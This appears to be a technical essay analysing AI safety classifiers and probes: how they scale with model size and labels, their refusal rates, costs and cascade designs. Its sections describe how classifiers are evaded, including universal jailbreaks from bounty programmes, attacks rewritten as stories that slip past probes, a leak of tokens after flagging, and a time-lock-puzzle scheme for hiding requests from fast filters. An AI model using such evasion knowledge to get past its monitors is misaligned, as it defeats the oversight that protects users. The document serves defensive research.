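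GLiGuard's response average depends heavily on one test, SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and the next best model scored 70.5. Without that test, GLiGuard's average is 6.5 points below Qwen3Guard's. GLiGuard does particularly badly on responses from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound harmful. It scored 74.3 there, compared with 92.1 for Qwen3Guard and 94.7 for WildGuard. Its developers list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem for future work. A larger model might handle such cases better, but PolyGuard-Qwen, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as GLiGuard, scored 63.4 on XSTest.

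All nine test sets are public, so they might not reveal a drop in accuracy like Qwen3Guard's on Young's new prompts. F1 is also a poor guide to performance at very low false-positive rates. A classifier with 0.3 billion parameters can compete with larger ones on standard tests, but it may still be much worse than they are when an attacker disguises a harmful prompt in a new way.

### Probes on larger models

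A probe has few parameters of its own, so the relevant model size is mostly that of the model it guards. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how a probe's performance depends on this size and on the number of labelled examples. They trained probes for 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and one million labels.

Researchers had to build harder tests before they could measure the effect of model size, because a probe scores almost perfectly on an easy test whatever model it reads. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. With only 32 labels, a probe on a seven-billion-parameter model reached 0.90 on half of the datasets. Easy tests may also help explain why GLiGuard scores about as well as much larger models on public tests.

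The new datasets consist of pairs that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In one pair, a request asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home, and its harmless twin asks the same about stage money. There are six datasets:

| Dataset | What the probe has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Truth | True and false statements of fact |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user who is right, or with one who is wrong |
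| Policy violation | Content that breaks a given rule, or doesn't |
| General harm | Harmful and harmless requests |
| Jailbreak | Harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak |
| Prompt injection | Harmful and harmless requests hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as a web page |

Wu and Wei tested two kinds of probe. One reads a single layer at the last token of the prompt. The other is the streaming probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reads every layer and scores every token. They measured each probe's error as

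E = 1 − AUROC

so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect.

For the streaming probe on the truth dataset, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The seven sizes lie close to a power law,

E(N) = 0.15 N^−0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^−0.22, or 0.86, so it cuts the error by about 14%. Halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

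A larger model also gives the streaming probe more layers to read and more weights to fit, so the improvement might have come from the probe rather than the model. Wu and Wei checked this with pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes. The larger model's error was still about 30% lower on average, as the power law predicts. Replacing the linear part of the last-token probe with a small neural network made almost no difference. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from the larger model's activations, which represent the distinction in a form that is easier for the probe to read.

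Probe design matters less on large models. With a million labels, the streaming probe's AUROC on truth was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

### How many labels a probe needs

With only a few labels, a probe is close to guessing on any model. As the labels increase, its error falls from 0.5 towards the floor E(N), which is the lowest error that a model of that size allows. Wu and Wei found that a simple formula describes this well. After D labels, the fraction of the distance still to cover is

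D₀ / (D₀ + D)

where D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway. On truth, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway and the largest about 240. Across the seven sizes, D₀ fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of N, so they replaced the seven values with B/√N, where B is a single constant. Substituting this gives

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

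with B = 3,400 for the streaming probe on truth.

Qwen's "7B" model has 7.6 billion parameters, so its error floor is 0.15 × 7.6^−0.22, or about 0.096. The probe's error falls halfway from guessing (0.5) to this floor after 3,400/√7.6, or about 1,230 labels. With 10,000 labels, the fraction of that distance remaining is 1,230/(1,230 + 10,000), or 11%. The full distance is 0.404, so the formula gives an error of 0.096 + 0.11 × 0.404, or about 0.14.

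The same calculation for other sizes and label counts gives:

| Qwen2.5 model | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 7.6 billion | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

According to the formula, a probe on the largest model does about as well with 1,000 labels as one on the smallest model does with a million. Beyond a certain point, more labels can't make up for a small model. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels lowers the error from 0.14 to 0.10, and another tenfold increase lowers it by less than 0.005.

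The formula predicts slightly better accuracy for this model than was measured. The model's probe needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, and it never quite reached 0.10. Across all 70 measurements, the formula's predictions were typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115. Larger models also don't always need fewer labels. To reach an error of 0.20, the probe on the 7.6-billion-parameter model needed 6,200 labels, twice as many as the probe on a model less than half its size.

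Separate classifiers also improve with more data. Sharma and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on different fractions of their dataset, and the classifiers trained on larger fractions caught substantially more attacks. Training on attacks with more kinds of disguise also generally helped. "More labels" can mean more examples of familiar attacks or examples of new ones. Wu and Wei mostly varied the number of familiar examples, because all their datasets drew on the same pool of material.

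### Differences between families and tasks

The power law holds in all five families, but its slope varies a lot. Doubling model size cuts the streaming probe's error on truth by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family, 21% in Gemma-4, 14% in Qwen2.5, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3. At these rates, halving the error would require a model about 5.5 times as large in the Qwen3.5 family and almost 800 times as large in Ministral-3.

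The Ministral-3 figure is not a reliable forecast, because it comes from three models and the largest has less than four times as many parameters as the smallest. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, the exponent ranged from −0.08, meaning that the larger model was slightly worse, to 0.57. The exponent stabilised once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Of the other families, only Qwen3.5 covers a range that wide.

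The constant B also varies, from about 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5, so a developer can't apply one family's constants to another.

The differences between tasks are just as large. These are the results for the streaming probe on Qwen2.5, with the measured number of labels that it needed to reach an error of 0.10:

| Dataset | Error multiplied by, for each doubling in size | Labels needed, 7.6 billion parameters | Labels needed, 72 billion |
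|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Truth | 0.86 | Not reached | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | Not reached | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

Policy violation may be hard partly because its labels are less reliable, as they mix human votes with the verdicts of language models.

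The most important comparison for a safety classifier is between the general harm and jailbreak datasets, because the jailbreak dataset contains mostly the same requests, disguised by jailbreaks. On the 7.6-billion-parameter model, the fitted floor is 0.023 for the plain requests and 0.113 for the disguised ones, nearly five times as high. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the floors are 0.009 and 0.071, a ratio of nearly eight. A larger guarded model makes both kinds of request easier to detect, but the floor falls by a much larger proportion for the plain ones, which the model was more likely to refuse anyway.

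This test is harder in one way than detecting jailbreaks in real traffic, because the harmless requests are inside jailbreaks too and the probe can't succeed just by recognising a jailbreak. In real traffic, few people use a jailbreak to ask for something harmless, such as stage money, so a classifier can treat the jailbreak as evidence of harm.

### Predicting the next model

The laws would be most useful to a developer who wants to know how well a probe will work on a new model before collecting labels for it. Wu and Wei tested this use by fitting the laws to the smaller models in a family and predicting the error on the next size up. Of the 72 predictions made with the largest number of labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line through the last two models, 54% of the predictions were within 0.02.

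Being off by 0.02 matters little when the true error is 0.15 but a lot when it is 0.03. The law predicted 72% of the errors to within a quarter of their true value, compared with 49% for assuming that each model would have the same error as the last one. The law is therefore more accurate, though neighbouring models are similar enough that assuming no change often works. Predicting the error at every number of labels was harder, and only 47% of those predictions were within 0.02 of the true value.

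Predicting across larger jumps in model size is a better test of the law. From only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models (up to three billion parameters), the law predicted the error of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases. Predictions that assumed the error would not change were that close in 23% of cases. Wu and Wei also tried formulas that allow the error to level off above zero as models and datasets grow, and found almost no sign of levelling off in this range. These data don't show whether the trend continues in much larger models.

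The researchers also used the laws to decide whether more labels or a larger model would reach a target error with the smaller product of parameters and labels. They were right in 33 of 45 cases, compared with 26 for the best alternative rule. In practice, developers rarely choose the size of a chat model to suit the probe, so the laws are mainly useful for deciding how many labels to collect.

Many new models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, so it is unclear whether to put the total or the active size into the law. One such Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The law gives an error of 0.028 for the total size and 0.089 for the active size. The last-token probe's measured error was 0.044, as if the model were an ordinary one somewhat smaller than its total size.

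### From ranking errors to missed attacks

An AUROC close to 1 can still mean poor detection at the false-positive rates that developers accept. The bell-curve assumption gives a rough idea of how poor. These estimates use the fitted floors for Qwen2.5 and a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless examples:

| Guarded model | General harm, error | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreak, error | Harmful requests caught |
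|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 billion parameters | 0.023 | 39% | 0.113 | 8% |
| 72 billion | 0.009 | 60% | 0.071 | 16% |

With the larger model, the probe catches roughly twice the share of jailbreaks but still misses more than four in five. Real score distributions may not follow bell curves, and a harmless prompt that differs from a jailbreak by only a word or two is much harder to recognize as harmless than an ordinary conversation. Anthropic's streaming probe did far better when its threshold blocked 0.1% of WildChat, which contains few such prompts. The estimates are still a reason not to read an error of 0.07 as "the probe catches 93% of attacks".

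Wu and Wei also refitted the laws to the share of positive examples that the probe missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the fits were about as close as before. This suggests that misses at a strict threshold also fall predictably with model size and the number of labels. However, a close fit doesn't show how many attacks the probe misses, and the threshold at 0.1% depends on only about 18 of the 18,000 harmless test examples.

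None of the tests involved an attacker who could try again after being blocked. The jailbreak dataset uses 261 jailbreaks, and the researchers split it into training and test data by request, not by jailbreak, so the test measures how well a probe recognises new requests inside familiar jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues kept whole types of disguise out of their training data, so their result is better evidence that size helps against new attacks, even though it covers fewer models.

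### Before and after reward training

All 20 main models were base models, so the signals these probes detected existed before any reward training. Wu and Wei also tracked how the truth signal developed during pretraining. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the last-token probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the finished base model.

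Post-training usually reduced classifier error a little further. With 100,000 labels, the error on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 was between 60% and 87% of that on the base models, and it fell with model size at about the same rate. On a post-trained Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, however, the error was slightly higher than expected from the trend in the base models.

OLMo-3's developers released a version of the models after each stage of later training, which gives some idea of which stages matter. With a million labels, fine-tuning on example answers lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's error from 0.111 to about 0.096. The error stayed within 0.002 of that figure after preference training with DPO and in the final chat model. With only 1,000 labels, preference training lowered this model's error from 0.16 to 0.14, but it had no such effect on the 32-billion-parameter model.

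These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward training is the source of the safety signal that probes read. But they concern the truth of simple statements, which preference training may barely affect. Refusal training deals directly with harmful requests, so it could do more to improve a probe that detects them.

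## Classifier size, running cost and refusal rates

The developer decides how many harmless requests a classifier blocks by choosing its threshold, so a larger classifier doesn't automatically block fewer. The developer could set either a small probe or a large language model to block 0.1% of them. A more accurate classifier lets the developer catch more harm at the same refusal rate, or block fewer harmless requests while catching the same amount of harm.

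### What a better classifier changes

Take the earlier bell-curve example, with harmless exchanges centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A weaker classifier centres harmful exchanges on 4, and a stronger one centres them on 5. These are some of the thresholds the developer could choose:

| Classifier | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1.8% | 97% |
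| Weaker | 0.1% | 82% |
| Weaker | 0.002% | 46% |
| Stronger | 0.1% | 97% |
| Stronger | 0.002% | 82% |

A developer who switches to the stronger classifier can keep blocking one in 1,000 harmless exchanges and catch 97% of harmful ones instead of 82%. Alternatively, they can keep catching 82% and block only about one in 46,000 harmless exchanges. If they copy over the old threshold, they get the first result and users notice no difference.

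As with the two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a difference in thresholds can look like a difference in ability. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, asked three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models to identify prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. Flash Lite is the cheapest of the three and Pro the most expensive. The harmless prompts here are cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, and the last column is an estimate based on the bell curves:

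| Model | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught | Attacks caught at a 10% false-positive rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 25.5% | 88.6% | 72% |
| Flash | 14.1% | 91.4% | 88% |
| Pro | 6.7% | 84.0% | 89% |

Pro flagged half as many harmless prompts as Flash but missed nearly twice as many attacks. By the estimate, the two models distinguish attacks from harmless prompts about equally well, and Pro behaves like Flash with a higher threshold for flagging. Flash Lite is worse than both at telling them apart. The percentages imply that there were only about 150 harmless prompts, so Pro flagged only about 11 fewer of them than Flash.

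The models gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust. They tried eight other sets of instructions and saw no significant improvement.

Sharma and colleagues instead held the catch rate fixed and measured false positives. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions from two chemistry exams. However, they fixed robustness at only 20%, which apparently means that each classifier caught a fifth of the attacks. A developer would use a much lower threshold, where the benefit of size could differ.

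### From 44% to 0.38 percentage points

Anthropic's refusal rates first fell sharply when it moved to a smaller classifier. The prototype from the bug-bounty programme used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Sharma and colleagues had prioritised robustness. They then made new classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules for the same four kinds of weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). These had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

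That is about a 25th of the prototype's rate. The researchers also expanded the list of allowed topics, added more kinds of disguise to the training data and reset the thresholds. They made these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one helped, but the smaller model evidently didn't prevent the improvement.

The best-known figure, a 0.38 percentage point increase in the refusal rate, comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. A classifier with fewer forbidden topics has fewer chances to block someone by mistake, so comparing 0.38 directly with 44% exaggerates the progress. This version also added less to the refusal rate and cost less to run than any of the three classifiers made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet without fine-tuning it.

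The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the compute cost of running the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Nearly all of the classifiers' cost therefore came from processing prompts. The estimate assumes that the output classifier processes each finished response once, although in live use it checks the response as it streams.

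The refusal rate in one subject can also be much higher than the average over all traffic. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the guarded model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic.

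If 1% of conversations were about chemistry, blocking 3.4% of them would add 0.034 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A company could easily overlook that increase, but a chemist who asked 30 questions a day would have about one blocked each day. Harmless chemistry questions are blocked more often partly because they resemble the forbidden material more closely than a request for a poem does, so their classifier scores overlap more with those of forbidden requests. A developer who checks false positives only on general conversations will therefore underestimate how often the classifier blocks chemists' harmless questions.

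### Four systems compared

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with their own version of the earlier design. The cost column lists each system's cost relative to that version, which is set to 100, not relative to the cost of the guarded model.

| System | Relative running cost | Production refusal rate | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
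|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier is a single Haiku-sized model that reads the prompt, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the guarded model writes it. It cost 50% more to run than the first system because that system's output classifier was a smaller model. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the first system's rate. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need a special training method, because their existing input classifier worked well when it could also read the response.

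The first row describes the same kind of system as the one with the 0.38-point increase, so 0.073% looks like a new measurement of the same thing. But nearly everything about the two measurements differs:

| | 0.38-point increase | 0.073% refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Limit on false positives when setting thresholds | Up to 0.5 points more on longer WildChat conversations, and 5% on single messages | 0.1% of WildChat |
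| Output classifier | Made from Claude 3.5 Haiku | Made from a smaller internal model |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Measured on | 5,000 sampled conversations | The first week of live traffic |

The second system covered more kinds of weapons and still refused less often, so the stricter limit on false positives is probably the main reason for its lower refusal rate.

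Anthropic publicly describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original's 0.38%. The drop from 0.073% is a little under a third, and the final rate is higher than those of the two systems in between. Even these differences may reflect who was using Claude at the time, because the systems guarded different models in different periods. The final figure comes from a month in which the new system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its verdicts taking effect.

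The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, they would find one or none 48% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because testers build on what has worked before. The last row is therefore weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust, and no evidence that the much lower running cost made it less robust.

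Cunningham and colleagues also changed the testing programme before the tests in the last two rows. They replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria. The practice questions and higher top reward should have made the later tests harder to withstand, but the new target questions may have been easier or more difficult than the old ones.

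Testers found four universal jailbreaks, which got the first system to answer every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own account. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none for either cascade. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, with substantial effort, so failing to find one in a bounty programme doesn't prove that none exists.

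### What a cascade costs

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on an average exchange, c₂ the cost of running the second stage on it, and f the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Every exchange costs c₁, and a fraction f of them cost c₂ as well. The average cost is

C = c₁ + f · c₂

Cunningham and colleagues used this formula in their 2025 study of classifiers that share the guarded model's computation. They counted only harmless prompts in f, because harmful ones are too rare to affect the total cost. A cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything if C < c₂, or equivalently if f < 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates less than two-thirds of traffic.

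In the cascade without a probe, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second to run on the same traffic, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that total, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating half as much traffic would lower the total by only about 12%, so they needed a cheaper first stage to save much more.

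A probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. With c₁ close to zero, the formula becomes C = f · c₂, so halving the share of escalated traffic halves the added computation.

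We can check this against the published figures. If the cascade without a probe has a cost of 27.8 on the table's scale, and that equals 0.433 × c₂, then c₂ is about 64. The final system's second stage is also made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to it. The final system's cost should therefore be 0.055 × 64, or 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

By the same arithmetic, only part of the saving came from the cascade. The older exchange classifier cost 150, and running the new second stage on everything would cost about 64, so a newer small model and a more efficient pipeline cut the cost by a factor of 2.3. The two-stage design cut it by another factor of 2.3, for a total of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at 3, which would leave 1.8 for the cascade. On either estimate, a developer who used the two-stage design with the older models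 and pipeline would save much less than reported.

Anthropic says the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute, such as Sonnet 4.5, on which Anthropic measured the refusal rate. The 1% and the earlier 23.7% therefore have different baselines, but the compute saving would still be large even after a severalfold correction.

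Nearly all of the first stage's escalations can be mistakes, because the second stage makes the final decision. If the final system escalates 5.5% of traffic and blocks 0.05%, it blocks about one in 110 escalated exchanges. A user whose question about mustard allergies is escalated by mistake will usually still get an answer, perhaps after a short delay.

Missed attacks are harder to correct. In a simple cascade, the share of attacks caught is

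P(caught) = P(escalated) × P(caught by the second stage | escalated)

If the first stage escalates 90% of attacks, even a perfect second stage can't catch more than 90%. For the cascade that has no probe, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first-stage threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. The first stage may still miss attacks that testers haven't tried.

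A system can also fail at the connections between its components. In the bounty programme for Anthropic's prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let users see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the response. Cunningham and colleagues now recommend testing the whole system as users will encounter it, and a cascade has more connections to test than a single classifier.

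### Choosing a first stage

With a fixed budget, an inexpensive first stage can escalate more traffic. Suppose that the second stage costs as much to run as the guarded model and that the developer will accept a total overhead of 5%. The cost formula then determines how many harmless prompts each first stage in Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 study could escalate (some of the costs are illustrative, as before):

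| First stage | Cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Harmless prompts it can escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| Next smallest separate classifier | 2% | 3% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 0.75% |

The retrained layer is the most accurate of these by itself, but it would use most of the compute budget before the second stage ran. In the study, the moving-average probe was the best first stage for overheads below 5%, though the retrained layer generally did better over most of the range tested. Using either one as the first stage cut the compute used by the full-size classifier by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance on the fixed test set.

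The probe in Google's cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model for classification. Anthropic's final system instead sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage, however high its probe score. Google's design avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but it has no second classifier to correct the probe when a harmless prompt scores above the upper threshold.

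The researchers judged each system by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Referring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Referring more than the best share made the results worse, presumably because Flash then overruled the probe when the probe was right. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The formula implies that this cascade, with a nearly free probe, referred only about 2% of prompts.

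Using Pro instead of Flash as the second stage didn't help, even though the estimate understated Pro's cost by leaving out its reasoning tokens. So a more capable second stage isn't always worth its price, especially if the developer can't tune its threshold.

The probe was much weaker when another model had rewritten the attacks as stories. It missed 42% of these, while Flash missed 21%. In a cascade, Flash can't catch a rewritten attack if the probe scores it low enough to let it through. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google still used their findings when it deployed probes in Gemini against cyberattacks. The alternative there may be to check far fewer conversations.

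OpenAI has used a third kind of first stage, which sorts by topic. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first classifier in the system described for GPT-5 (2025) only decided whether content was about biology, and a more expensive classifier then judged whether it was harmful. Recognising biology is probably easier than recognising a disguised request for a weapon, so a small model may be good enough. But f is then at least the share of traffic about biology, including harmless content. This works well for a rare topic but badly for a common one like programming, where a filter for cyberattacks might have to escalate a large share of all traffic.

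### How small a classifier can be

None of these experiments gives a minimum size for a classifier. Anthropic's separate classifiers improved as their running cost rose from 0.6% to 25% of the guarded model's, with no clear point at which they became good enough. A probe is far smaller still, but it depends on the guarded model's computation. The concern is that a small classifier working only from the text may be unable to decode something that the guarded model can.

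Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a filter running much faster than the language model it protects can't always detect harmful prompts. For any source of innocent prompts that produces many different ones, there is a model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful outputs, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The result holds even if the filter's designers can query the model while training the filter, provided the filter can't use the model's weights or architecture once it is running.

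The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, r is a random number below n, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. A solver has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. For a tiny example, let n be 33, r be 2 and t be 10. Ten squarings lead to 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With enormous primes and a large t, the shortcut is still quick, while the slow route takes as long as the puzzle's creator wants.

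In the proof, the attacker encrypts a request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key, and hides the result in a prompt that a fast filter can't distinguish from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the decrypted requests. They choose t so that the model has time to do this and the filter doesn't. Because the filter fails for lack of time, more or better training data wouldn't help.

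They also prove that prompt filters can fail even when given much more time, as long as that time grows only polynomially. This requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with them or by holding the private key that matches a public key. These results rest on weaker cryptographic assumptions than those based on time-lock puzzles, but they assume a more malicious model.

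The theorem is about what some model could do, and it doesn't establish that Claude or Gemini contains anything like a puzzle solver. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. The warning is fair, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often a real classifier will fail. The theorem also gives no safe ratio of sizes, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a classifier with a tenth of the guarded model's compute is too small.

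It also covers only filters that read the prompt. An exchange classifier reads the response too, so it can recognise a mustard gas recipe in plain language however well the attacker hid the request. Ball and colleagues prove separately that output filters can fail even if they use more computation than the model. To do so, they construct both a model and a definition of harm under which an output is harmful because of a puzzle hidden inside it. They note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem applies better to something like a business plan with obscure consequences than to a recipe for a known weapon.

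The theorem also does not rule out probes, because it assumes a filter without access to the model's internals. The constructed model has to decrypt the request before following it, so the decrypted request must appear somewhere in its computation. A linear probe might not be able to read it there, but the argument that a filter lacks the time to decrypt the request no longer applies.

Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would defeat its purpose, because the developer could use the filter's underlying model instead and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. The part of this argument about running cost is weaker for a cascade. If a probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, a second stage as large as the guarded model would add only about 5.5% to the running cost, less than a quarter of the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system. An attacker who wanted to exploit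 a small classifier would then have to keep the probe's score low to avoid escalation, so the probe's resistance to direct attack would matter more than the size of the second stage.
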